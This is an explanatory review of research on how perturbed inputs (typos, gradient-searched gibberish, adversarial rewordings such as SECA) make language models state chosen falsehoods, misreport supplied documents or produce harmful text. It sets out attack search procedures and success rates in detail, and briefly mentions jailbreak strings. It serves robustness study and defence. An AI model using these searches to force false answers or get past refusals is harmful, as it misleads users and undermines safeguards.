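# Hallucinated and toxic output from language models under perturbed input

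## What are input perturbations, hallucination and toxic output?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots and writing assistants run on such models. Sometimes a change to the input that a person would hardly notice turns a correct answer into a false one, or a polite answer into an abusive one. An input perturbation is any change to the input that researchers compare with an unchanged original. Some perturbations happen by accident, as when a user mistypes a word. Others come from a deliberate search for inputs that make the model fail. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, reported that slight changes of wording could lead to "unfactual, offensive, or plagiarized text". Most of the models in that survey had not yet had the extra training that turns a text predictor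 into an assistant. Current models are far stronger, but researchers were still finding such failures in 2026.

### From text to probabilities

Before a model processes a sentence, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Chang and Bergen, "This is preposterous!" becomes six tokens: "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and the exclamation mark. Common English words usually stay whole, but words in other languages split into more pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

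The model then scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would fit next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one. *Large Language Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

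A language model need not pick the most likely token. Most systems choose a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after sharpening or flattening them with a setting called temperature. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.1 raises the probability of "all" to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 lowers it to 0.27, close to an even draw. The same question can therefore get different answers even when the input is unperturbed, which complicates nearly every measurement in this field.

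To get the probability of a whole answer, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. If "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" then follows with 0.77, "all the" has a probability of about 0.34. Over a long answer the product becomes tiny, so researchers take logarithms and add them:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the input and *y* is an answer of *T* tokens. For "all the", the sum is −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08, and a value closer to zero means a more likely answer. Every term depends on *x*, so changing one word in the question can shift the probability of every token in the answer. Each term also depends on the answer's earlier tokens, so a bad first token can make the rest of an explanation wrong. Someone who wants a particular wrong answer can try to change the input in ways that raise that answer's log-probability.

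### Kinds of perturbation

Perturbations differ first in where they come from. Natural noise arises unintentionally from typing, speech recognition, scanning, or words left in a prompt by mistake. Random changes follow a mechanical rule, which may or may not resemble real noise. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses one rule of each kind. The crude rule replaces characters with any letter, digit or common punctuation mark, and the realistic one replaces them only with neighbouring keys on the keyboard. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) built typing errors that resemble human slips and found that models performed differently on these than on naive ones, so a test with uniformly random characters is weak evidence of how they handle real typing errors.

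An adversarial perturbation requires a search, in which someone tries many changes to the input, measures how each affects the model, and keeps the most damaging. Researchers often use "adversarial" more loosely. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) applies the label "adversarial attack" to a routine that inserts random characters into words, although the routine does not search for damaging changes and its stated purpose is to simulate natural errors.

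Perturbations also differ in what they preserve. A typing error changes the spelling but usually not the meaning. A rewording can replace most of the words with other correctly spelled ones and keep the meaning, while some changes preserve neither spelling nor meaning. *perturber* (2026), a software service that generates perturbations, can rewrite text with different vocabulary, in plainer language, in the voice of an invented persona, or by translating it into another language and back. Translating through a more distant language causes more drift. According to its documentation, a paraphrase can also improve accuracy, so perturbations don't always make output worse.

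Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) present *SECA*, a method that searches for harmful rewordings. They compare several ways of altering the question "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?", to which the correct answer is 12.

| Change | Altered question | Same meaning? | Reads naturally? | What an answer other than 12 would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | The question with stray symbols in and after its words | Doubtful | No | The model fails on text that few ordinary users would type |
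| Instruction to lie | The question after the words "Respond falsely" | No | Yes | The model followed an instruction |
| Changed meaning | "What is the value of p in 24 = 3p?" | No | Yes | Nothing, since the correct answer is now 8 |
| True rewording | "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" | Yes | Yes | The wording alone changed the answer |

A model is robust if its answer stays correct when its input changes in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. The instruction to lie and the changed equation both give a reason for a different answer, so neither tests robustness. Refusal tests are different because the tester is trying to get past a safeguard, so a fictional pretext that does so counts as a success. Liang and colleagues also exclude gibberish, which they consider too unrealistic to reveal much about everyday use. That seems right, but attackers don't need to type naturally,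 so failures on gibberish are still evidence about security.

In the third row of the table, the equations 24 = 2p and 24 = 3p differ by a single character, so an automated test based on textual similarity would rate the two questions as close even though their answers differ. Liang and colleagues therefore require each version of a question to imply the other, as do Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*.

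### What counts as a failure

Hallucination is fluent output that is false or that the supplied text does not support. A false statement about the world is a factuality error. Liang and colleagues show one with the algebra question in multiple-choice form. Given the original wording, the model chose 12. Given the true rewording, it chose 8, which is wrong, and that choice led to bogus arithmetic, with a string of divisions that ended in 8 and a statement that doubling 8 gives 24.

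A faithfulness error is output that does not match the text in the prompt. If a company's accounts show revenue of $3 million and the model's summary gives $5 million, the summary is unfaithful. Sharma and colleagues call this intrinsic hallucination, and use extrinsic hallucination for claims that the model's training data do not support. A true answer can still be unfaithful. FaithEval, one of their test sets, asks questions about deliberately false passages, so a model that answers correctly from general knowledge is marked wrong.

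Toxic output is insulting, hateful, threatening or sexually abusive text, such as a homework assistant telling a pupil that they are worthless. Researchers usually identify it with a classifier, a second program that scores text for abuse. Jurafsky and Martin warn that these classifiers often flag harmless writing in minority dialects such as African American English, so the scores should be read with some caution.

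Harmful compliance differs from toxicity: it means giving help that developers trained the model to refuse. In the textbook's example, a user asks how to embezzle money. The desired reply points out that embezzlement is a felony and declines, while the undesired reply starts to explain a method. That explanation could be polite, in which case a toxicity classifier would not flag it. Abusive output may also contain no dangerous help, so results for one are little evidence about the other.

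### Counting failures

The usual headline number is the attack success rate, the share of test items on which a perturbation produces the failure sought. Much depends on which items go into the denominator. Sharma and colleagues count only questions that the model first answered faithfully:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{items faithful before, unfaithful after, with the same meaning}}{\text{items faithful before}}$$

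This rule excludes questions the model could never answer, so the failures it counts can be attributed to the perturbation. It also makes the attack success rate larger than the drop in accuracy. Rewording FaithEval questions for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, reduced the share of faithful answers from 72% to 22%, a drop of 50 percentage points, but the attack success rate was 70%.

Some studies sample several answers to each question and count the question as a failure if any answer fails. This method, called best-of-*K* scoring, can produce high failure rates even on unperturbed questions. Liang and colleagues kept only questions on which every model they tested gave the correct option the highest probability. On the unperturbed mathematics questions in this set, Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, hallucinated 8% of the time on a single try. Over 30 tries, it hallucinated at least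 once on 73% of the questions. A best-of-30 figure for perturbed questions can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the best-of-30 figure for the originals.

A tester's methods of searching for perturbations that cause failures are limited by how much of the model the tester can see. White-box access includes the model's internals, including gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. Anyone can have this access to an open-weight model, because its developer has published the parameters. Gray-box access includes the output probabilities but not the internals, which is enough to compute the log-probability of a wrong answer. With black-box access, the tester sees only the output text, as a customer does. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, likewise sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

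For thousands of items, a judge model, which is a language model with written grading instructions, usually decides whether an answer is false or whether two questions mean the same. Sharma and colleagues compared their judge with two human annotators on 150 examples using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge scored 0.80 and 0.86 against the two annotators for hallucination, but only 0.68 and 0.64 for sameness of meaning. The judge that Liang and colleagues used for sameness of meaning never rejected a rewording that a human had accepted, but it also passed many that humans did not accept. One annotator agreed with 77% of the pairs it passed, and the other with 68%. Some apparent hallucinations may therefore be reasonable answers to questions whose meaning had changed.

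What counts as a hallucination depends on the grading instructions as much as on the grader. Sharma and colleagues count a response as unfaithful when the model says it cannot answer although the passage contains the answer, and they designed several of their searches to produce that reply. Such abstentions appeared in 33% to 56% of the successful attacks on the open models. They are failures, but less serious ones than the invented facts a reader may take "hallucination" to mean.

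### Average case and worst case

Adversarial perturbations were first studied in images. From 2013, researchers showed that small distortions could make an image classifier, a program that labels what a picture contains, give the wrong label. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) describes these distortions as "carefully crafted to confuse a classifier". Text has no pixels to alter, so researchers next tried swapping characters and words. HotFlip, a method from 2018, used a text classifier's gradients to find the swaps that raised its error most, and later methods substituted synonyms to keep the sentence readable. Researchers then developed trigger phrases, short strings that push a model towards a chosen kind of output across many different inputs. By 2023 they had found similar strings that made chat models answer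 requests they would normally refuse, and they have since turned to rewordings that a person would accept as normal.

This history left the field with two meanings of "robust", which Hendrycks and Dietterich separate with a pair of formulas. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* an input and *y* its correct label. Average-case robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

where *c* is a corruption such as blur or snow, drawn from a set *C* roughly as often as it occurs in the world. Worst-case robustness is

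$$\min_{\|\delta\| < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

where δ is any distortion smaller than a budget *b*, and the minimum picks out the most harmful. They also define a third quantity, the chance that the output stays the same under a small change. A model can do well on that one by being consistently wrong.

A language model's average-case and worst-case failure rates can differ greatly. Suppose a question has a thousand natural rewordings and the model fails on one of them. If users are equally likely to choose any of the rewordings, the average failure rate is 0.1%. A perfect search would find the failing one every time, so the worst-case rate for that question is 100%. Someone running a customer helpline would need the average rate, while someone defending it against sabotage would need the worst-case rate. Hendrycks and Dietterich observe that speech recognition researchers long concentrated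 on the average case because street noise and background chatter are always present.

Errors under random noise and errors under adversarial changes are related, at least for images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) shows mathematically that if a classifier makes any errors under random noise, small adversarial changes to noisy images must also exist. Training against adversarial changes also improved performance on many ordinary corruptions, but made it significantly worse on fog and altered contrast. The proof relies on the geometry of continuous noise, and sentences do not vary continuously, so it only suggests that a similar relationship might hold for text.

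Worst-case figures are also limited because nobody can check every possible input. Sharma and colleagues describe their aim as a lower bound on faithfulness, but a search that finds some failures cannot rule out others, so the model's true worst-case faithfulness may be lower than the search measures. Their results varied widely with the search method. On the FaithEval questions, Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 11% when the search swapped in synonyms and 61% when it rewrote the whole question.

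## Can altered tokens make a model assert a chosen falsehood?

Yao, Ning and colleagues at Peking University showed in *LLM Lies* (2023) that altered tokens could make two small open models assert a chosen falsehood. They began with a false sentence and searched for an input that would make the model produce it. One target was Vicuna-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters built on Meta's Llama. When they asked it who won the 2020 US presidential election, it named Joe Biden. After the search swapped a few tokens in the question, it named Donald Trump.

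### How the search works

Yao and colleagues collected general-knowledge questions and the model's correct answers, then made each answer false by replacing its subject, verb or object. "The founder of Apple is Steve Jobs" became "The founder of Apple is Barry Diller". The search then looks for the input that makes the false answer most probable:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\max_{x} \log P(\tilde{y} \mid x)$$

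Here ỹ is the fixed false answer, and *x* is the input, which the search may change. The log-probability is the sum over tokens described earlier.

Trying every possible swap would take too long, since a 20-token question and a vocabulary of 32,000 give about 640,000 ways to change a single token. Gradients offer a faster way to estimate each swap's effect. A model represents each token as an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the gradient gives the rate at which the false answer's log-probability would change as each number increased slightly. The search subtracts the old token's embedding from the new one's, multiplies each number in the result by the matching number in the gradient, and adds up the products. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the gradient was (0.5, −0.2). A new token whose embedding was higher by 1 on both numbers would score 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. One that was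 higher by 1 on only the second would score −0.2, so the search would prefer the first token.

These estimates are accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The method therefore uses them only to shortlist 256 tokens for each position. It then draws 1,024 single-token changes at random from the shortlists, measures the false answer's log-probability under each, keeps the change that makes it highest, and repeats the process. The method requires white-box access to the model.

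The search has two modes. The first, which Yao and colleagues call "weak semantic", starts from the real question and limits how many tokens may change. The second starts from 20 random tokens and does not require the result to mean anything.

### What the theorem proves

Yao and colleagues also offer a proof that such inputs must exist. It concerns attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. For each position, an attention block multiplies the embeddings of the tokens it can draw on by a matrix, *W*, and outputs a weighted average of the results, with weights that add up to one. Their theorem is that "we could get arbitrary output by perturbing the input", and they conclude that a language model can be made to give any response.

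The proof is easy to follow with two tokens. Let their embeddings be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and let *W* leave vectors unchanged. The output is (0.7, 0.3). Now suppose that someone wants the output (3, −2), which is the embedding of some other token. They add (2, −2) to the first embedding and (3, −3) to the second. Both embeddings are now (3, −2), and any weighted average of two identical vectors is that same vector. In general, with *A* for the weights and *e* for the embeddings, adding the difference between the target and each input gives

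$$\sum_j A_j W\big(e_j + (e_{\text{target}} - e_j)\big) = W e_{\text{target}} \sum_j A_j = W e_{\text{target}}$$

The algebra is correct, but the perturbation replaces the entire input, putting the target in every position. By that definition, any text is a perturbation of any other. The proof gives no reason to think that swapping a few tokens in a real question would be enough. It also covers only one attention block, whereas a language model stacks many, with other components between them.

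The word "arbitrary" is too strong even for a single block, because the construction makes every position's output the same. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that for a sizeable range of weight settings, an attention layer cannot produce certain pairs of outputs whatever its input. But for the transformer, the full architecture behind most language models, they prove a result like the one Yao and colleagues wanted. Each layer adds a limited amount to its input, so for any desired output there is some input that makes up the difference. They also found input embeddings from which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article that could not have been in its training data.

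That result still depends on choosing the embeddings freely, but a user can only choose tokens, each of which has one fixed embedding. Each token a chatbot generates also becomes part of its input. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that some outputs are unreachable in a simplified version of this process.

Experiments suggest that restricting an attack to real tokens limits it considerably. By adjusting embeddings directly, Yao and colleagues got Vicuna-7B to output 99.86% of the tokens in its vocabulary, all but roughly 45 rare ones. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, used real tokens instead. They took a short passage from Wikipedia and searched for a prefix of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. With Falcon-7B, another open model, they succeeded for 97% of the tokens that actually came next in the article, but for only 46%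 of targets drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking, from most to least likely. The gap between 99.86% and 46% is only a rough guide to the effect of the restriction, because the two studies used different models and a better search might have reached more tokens.

### Results on two models from 2023

The other model was LLaMA2-7B-chat, Meta's chat model of the same size. People judged whether each reply matched the planned falsehood. Yao and colleagues do not state how many questions they used, but all four success rates and their results for other prompt lengths are multiples of 1/26, so the last two columns of the table assume 26 questions.

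| Model | Search started from | Reported success | Successes out of 26 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | The real question | 92.31% | 24 | 76% to 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | Random tokens | 80.77% | 21 | 62% to 91% |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | The real question | 53.85% | 14 | 35% to 71% |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | Random tokens | 30.77% | 8 | 17% to 50% |

A sample of 26 questions is far too small to justify two decimal places. The difference between the models is probably real, but the difference between the two modes could be chance. Success on LLaMA2 rose from 23% with random strings of 10 tokens to 65% with strings of 30.

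The published examples also suggest that one of the success rates may be too high. For three of the four rows, the number of examples in the paper equals the number of successes in the table (21, 14 and 8), which suggests that the examples are the replies counted as successes. But of the 21 replies that Vicuna gave to random strings, about ten do not contain the planned falsehood. Two ask the user to clarify, and others correctly name Martin Luther King Jr., the lion and the piano. The match may be a coincidence, since the captions say that some examples are failures. If the match is not a coincidence, the success rate for that row was nearer 11 in 26, or 42%.

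Several of the LLaMA2 examples are also weaker evidence than they appear. In one, the model attributed *Romeo and Juliet* to Charles Dickens, then added that Shakespeare wrote it and Dickens did not. In another, it called Napoleon the 16th US president, then explained that he was never president. The search rewards only the target sentence, so the model can contradict it afterwards. LLaMA2 had already answered one of the questions wrongly before any tokens were changed, placing the South Pole at zero degrees latitude. One of the "false" answers, that the new millennium began in 2001, is correct by the usual way of counting calendar years.

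The mode that starts from a real question does not reliably preserve the question's meaning either, because it limits the number of token swaps instead of checking the meaning. Many of the altered questions are barely readable, and some contain at least part of the false target answer. The altered question about Apple's founder included "Barry", and the one about the 16th president included most of "Napoleon". Yao and colleagues noticed this and took it as support for their theorem, because the search was moving the input towards the target. A simpler explanation is that the search was adding hints to the question.

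### Making answers worse without choosing the falsehood

A model would almost never name Barry Diller by chance, so there is little need for a control when searching for one particular falsehood, but a search for any wrong answer needs one because models also make mistakes on unaltered questions. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) compared each model's answers to TruthfulQA questions, which some people get wrong because of common misconceptions, with and without extra tokens at the end of the question.

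The method searches without gradients. It keeps a small pool of candidate endings, extends each with several tokens to which the model assigns high probability, scores the results and keeps the best. These tokens make the endings read more naturally than random strings. The score is the perplexity of the model's answer, which measures how improbable the text is under the model. The search raises perplexity on the theory that a model led into improbable text will write worse answers, but it does not target a particular wrong answer.

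Crowd workers compared each answer with a reference answer. Wrong answers rose from 37% to 52% for Vicuna-7B and from 41% to 53% for LLaMA2-7B-chat. These increases are much smaller than the success rates that Yao and colleagues reported, but they are measured against a baseline, and the questions stayed intact.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The workers saw both versions of each question, so they could tell which answer came from the altered one. Ratings by GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model used as a second judge, showed larger increases, of 20.5 and 13 points. GPT-4-Turbo also rated 40% of LLaMA2's answers to altered questions irrelevant to the original question, while the workers rated 2% irrelevant. Sadasivan and colleagues treat the human ratings as the standard. Both sets of ratings showed that the extra tokens made answers worse.

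### What gibberish prompts contain

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, did a larger study of random-looking strings that produce a precise sentence. They used 800 target sentences and four models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and LLaMA2. The targets came from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a collection of threats, insults and other harmful text. For each target, they ran a gradient-guided search much like the one Yao and colleagues used, and counted a success only if the reply contained the target word for word.

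The search succeeded 66% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 40% on LLaMA2-7B for Wikipedia sentences. It succeeded more often for harmful sentences, at 81% and 55%, even though both models had received training meant to prevent such output. Success rates fell with length, from 91% and 71% for targets of up to ten tokens to below 20% and 10% for targets above 22 tokens. This is probably because the prompt mostly influences the first few tokens of a reply, after which the model relies increasingly on what it has already written.

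The prompts had some structure. By one measure of how predictable each token is from the one before, they fell between random strings and ordinary English. On average, about two of a prompt's 20 tokens also appeared in the target sentence, but prompts with more shared tokens did not work noticeably better. Other tokens were related to the source of the text. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki", which never appeared in the targets.

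The prompts were also fragile. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of those that had worked, and deleting the punctuation from LLaMA2's prompts broke 97%. Random typing errors would be very unlikely to produce such a string, so these results provide little evidence about ordinary mistakes.

Cherepanova and Zou also compared the gibberish with a plain request to repeat the target sentence. Their figures for Wikipedia targets imply that LLaMA2-7B gave each target token a typical probability of about 0.55 after successful gibberish and only 0.15 after the plain request. For Vicuna-7B the plain request worked better, at about 0.91 against 0.77, so getting that model to repeat the target didn't require an optimised string.

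Vicuna and LLaMA2 are now more than three years old, so their failure rates don't predict those of current models. Gibberish attacks also did worse than fluent rewordings in later comparisons.

### Is a forced falsehood a hallucination?

Yao and colleagues define a hallucination as any response that does not match reality. That definition includes every false sentence that the search makes the model produce, but also a false sentence that the model repeats on request and a line of dialogue in a story. Most people would exclude the last two, because the user got what they asked for.

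It seems fair to call a forced falsehood a hallucination if a person would still read the altered text as the same question and the text doesn't contain the answer. Vicuna could name the winner of the 2020 election when the question was unaltered. After a few tokens were changed, the question was still recognisable, but the model gave a fluent false answer without any sign of doubt. A reader who saw only the reply would be misled.

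Random strings don't ask anything, so a reply to one can be false but can't be a wrong answer. This objection is separate from the lack of realism that led Liang and colleagues to exclude gibberish. Jiang and Haghtalab compare forcing a known sentence out of a model to a game of "repeat after me", in which the attacker must already have the text and learns nothing new from the reply.

Cherepanova and Zou's results seem to me the best evidence on this question, because most of their targets were ordinary sentences. One successful prompt made Vicuna state, accurately, that Marouane Chamakh was a footballer who played as a forward. The same kind of search therefore produces true sentences as well as false ones. This shows that someone with access to a model's internals can steer it, which is a security problem, but not that the model tends towards falsehood.

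The subtitle of Yao and colleagues' paper, *Hallucinations are not Bugs, but Features as Adversarial Examples*, can mean that hallucination is built into the architecture and does not depend on training data. They argue for this by pointing out that random strings trigger false statements despite looking nothing like the training data. But training affects which sentences a search can force. Cherepanova and Zou succeeded with fewer than 3% of targets made of random tokens. They also tested a version of LLaMA2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The search could make the original model produce 66% of a set of sentences about the books, but the retrained one only 36%. Any architecture that lets a model repeat what it is told must also let it output false sentences, but that ability alone does not explain why a model would give a wrong answer to a clear question.

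The subtitle also echoes a 2019 paper on image classifiers by Ilyas and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, in which "features" are patterns in the data that help to predict the right label, although people can't see them. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found something similar in text in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They used two small models to search for gibberish versions of short passages about invented subjects, then gave the gibberish to five other models with questions in plain English. The models answered 80% of the questions correctly, compared with 98% for the original passages and 54% for passages with the words shuffled and symbols inserted. On simple arithmetic problems, they answered 54% correctly from the gibberish, 88% from the original text and 27% from the shuffled text.

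Gibberish can therefore carry content that models recover, including models not used in the search. This sense of "features" is better supported, but it weakens the claim about hallucination. One of the random strings that made Vicuna name Donald Trump included fragments of "elect", "Donald" and "American party". The falsehood was already in the input, since a sentence about Trump winning an election is a reasonable reading of those fragments.

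## Can a rewording that keeps the meaning cause a hallucination?

Unlike gibberish, a true rewording, such as the one of the algebra question about 24 = 2p, is something a person might type. If a model reliably answers the original correctly and the rewording wrongly, the change in wording caused the error. Several research groups have found such errors, including in models much stronger than Vicuna and LLaMA2. The reported error rate depends on whether the researchers searched for wordings that cause errors and how carefully they checked that the meaning stayed the same.

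### Rewordings chosen without a search

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of ordinary rewordings. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote several versions of each question, and the researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original. They kept a version only if the same model judged that it asked for exactly the same information as the original and a separate program found that the two implied each other. Human annotators checked about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and judged that 92% to 98% matched, depending on the test set.

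Thirteen models answered the questions, which came from two factual sets and two mathematics sets. Each model always chose its most likely next token, so random sampling could not explain any differences.

Average accuracy changed little. GPT-4.1 scored 76.3% on TruthfulQA with the original wording and 73.7% averaged over all wordings. Its score fell from 94.0% to 89.7% on school mathematics problems and from 38.3% to 37.4% on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Some models improved. Qwen 3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, rose from 35.7% to 38.6% on TruthfulQA.

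Individual answers changed much more than the averages. Faghih and colleagues marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and found the most common result across the wordings of each question. By that measure GPT-3.5 scored 52.7% on TruthfulQA, almost the same as its 52.3% with the original wording, because gains on some questions nearly cancelled out losses on others. The most common result differed from the original wording's result on 16% of the questions, and on 31% the wordings produced at least two different results.

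Most of the attack studies do not capture this cancellation because they count only questions that the model first answered correctly. They leave out rewordings that would have corrected a wrong answer, so even harmless rewording would appear to do some damage.

### How SECA searches for a harmful wording

SECA, the method that Liang and colleagues published in October 2025, works on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions. For each question, the researchers find the wrong option that the model considers most likely. They then search for a wording that makes the model more likely to choose it:

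$$\max_{x} \; \log P(y^{*} \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \text{ means the same as } x_0 \text{ and reads naturally}$$

Here *x*₀ is the original question, *x* is the reworded one, and *y\** is a single token, the letter of the wrong option. The objective is the same as in Yao and colleagues' search for altered tokens, but the limits on *x* are different and rule out gibberish and rewordings that change the question.

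The search keeps a pool of three wordings, which starts as three copies of the original question. In each round, GPT-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model, writes three new versions of each wording. A program measures the probability of the wrong letter under each of the nine new versions and keeps only those that raise it above the highest value so far. GPT-4.1-mini then checks that each remaining version and the original question entail each other, that the new version adds and omits nothing important, and that the correct answer is unchanged. The researchers give it the correct answer to make this easier. The three wordings that make the wrong letter most probable go into the next round.

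After at most 30 rounds, or 270 rewordings, the search returns the most harmful wording it has found. This takes about two minutes per question and requires gray-box access. The search doesn't test whether the text reads naturally. Liang and colleagues assume it does, because a language model wrote it, and the perplexity scores of the final wordings support this assumption.

One published sequence starts with "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" and ends with "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?" Most people would probably give both questions the same answer, but the last one drops "wild" and adds "historical" and "modern", which changes the meaning slightly.

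The prompt also makes the model name an option before explaining its choice. This lets the search target a single token, but it puts the model at a disadvantage on mathematics questions because it must answer before doing any working. Liang and colleagues count a success only if the model picks a wrong option and GPT-4.1 then judges its explanation to be false or unfaithful. They did not test reasoning models because these write out intermediate steps before answering, which makes the answer's position in the output hard to predict.

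### What SECA found

The main test set had 347 questions in 16 subjects. The published results include success rates by subject for one try and for 30 tries. The table shows the averages of these rates, with each subject weighted equally. GPT-4, which is in the table, and GPT-3.5 were tested on only the first 30% of the questions, or six to seven per subject.

| Model | Original, one try | SECA, one try | Original, 30 tries | SECA, 30 tries |
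|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 4% | 23% | 47% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7% | 29% | 56% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.4% | 17% | 7% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 18% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.6% | 25% | 5% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 29% | 6% | 34% |

Headline figures for SECA usually come from the last column, but the Llama models also failed on about half of the original questions within 30 tries. The single-try columns better show what a user would see after typing the harmful wording once.

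The OpenAI models show a different pattern. GPT-4 failed on 29% of the reworded questions at the first attempt and 34% within 30 attempts, so extra attempts made little difference. The search therefore made GPT-4 consistently wrong on a minority of questions and left it almost always right on the rest, whereas Llama 3 3B was occasionally wrong on most of the questions.

The search changed probabilities substantially even where it failed to change the answer. For GPT-4o mini, it raised the log-probability of the wrong letter by about 8.2 on average, which multiplies the probability by roughly 3,800. But a wrong letter that starts with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would still reach only about 4%.

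Failure rates also varied by subject. On a single try, GPT-4o mini failed on 34% of reworded questions in conceptual physics and 3% of those in international law. Liang and colleagues suggest that rewording does more harm when a question requires reasoning than when it mainly tests recall.

They also found that SECA's wordings were longer than the originals and used a more varied vocabulary, which they think may obscure the point of the question. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show it. They told GPT-4.1-nano to use wording that is "creative", "sophisticated" or "linguistically rich", so its rewordings would probably be longer and more varied whether or not they were harmful. A better test would compare the harmful rewordings with the ones the search discarded.

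A more serious doubt is whether the rewordings kept the meaning. Liang and colleagues report an equivalence error of zero, but the judge was GPT-4.1-mini, which had already filtered the same rewordings, so that result was almost guaranteed. The human annotators were stricter. If their acceptance rates of 68% and 77% applied to the successful attacks, the single-try rate for GPT-4o mini would fall from 18% to between 12% and 14%, still far above the 0.1% for the original questions. The true share of successful attacks that keep the meaning could be lower, because the search favours any wording that makes the wrong answer more likely, including wording that slightly changes the meaning.

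### Answers from supplied documents

Many companies give a model documents to answer from, so it doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. Sharma and colleagues tested whether rewording a question could make a model misreport such a document. Their search for rewordings could change the question but not the document.

The researchers had only black-box access to the closed models, so they could not compute the probability of a chosen answer. Instead, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to grade each answer on five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the passage supported every claim. A version of SECA used these grades to keep the wordings that produced the worst answers. In a second search method, PAIR, an attacking model revised its rewordings in response to the grades.

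The table shows the share of faithful answers before and after the SECA search. FailSafeQA consists of questions about long financial filings, and ANAH-v2 covers general topics with shorter passages. The FaithEval passages are deliberately false.

| Model | FailSafeQA (finance) | ANAH-v2 (general) | FaithEval (false passages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% → 84% | 100% → 86% | 86% → 48% |
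| GPT-5 nano | 98% → 72% | 100% → 78% | 84% → 42% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94% → 72% | 100% → 76% | 72% → 22% |
| GPT-5 chat | 96% → 82% | 100% → 90% | 92% → 38% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 98% → 46% | 100% → 60% | 82% → 36% |

Sharma and colleagues emphasise GPT-5 mini's 50-point drop on FaithEval. The same model dropped by 22 to 24 points when the documents were accurate. The FaithEval figure is relevant where a document contradicts what the model learned in training, for example because a law or a company's policy has since changed. The other two columns are a better guide for a system that answers from ordinary documents.

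The samples are small. Sharma and colleagues report using 100 questions per test set, but all 45 of their accuracy figures for closed models are even percentages. That would be very unlikely with 100 questions and suggests they used 50. With 50 questions, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 mini's 22% runs from 13% to 35%.

In the published examples, it is hard to tell a real failure from a false alarm. In one, a FaithEval passage claims that a facial tumour disease in Tasmanian devils is a non-infectious "cell-cycle disease". After the rewording, MiniMax M2.1 answered that it was a transmissible cancer, which is true but unfaithful to the passage. However, the rewording also changed the question from asking for the best description of the disease to asking which "modern biological classification" best fits an organism that spreads in this way.

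In another example, GPT-5 nano named five companies when asked to list all the subsidiaries mentioned in a bank's annual filing, but only three when asked what the corporation's "subsidiary companies" were. According to the passage, the corporation's bank had set up the other two, so the shorter list is a reasonable answer to the second question.

Other examples are clearer. In one, a passage described how farmers in Wyoming had wiped out the local hawks, after which their chickens suffered less disease. Asked what would most likely happen next, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly answered that disease would decrease. When the question was reworded to ask for "the most probable subsequent event", the model wrongly replied that it could not answer from the passage.

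In four of the nine published examples, the model wrongly declines to answer. Abstentions made up about 23% of all successful attacks on the closed models, a smaller share than for the open models. Invalid reasoning was the most common fault, at 29% for SECA and 36% for PAIR. Unsupported or invented content appeared in only 11% for SECA and 20% for PAIR.

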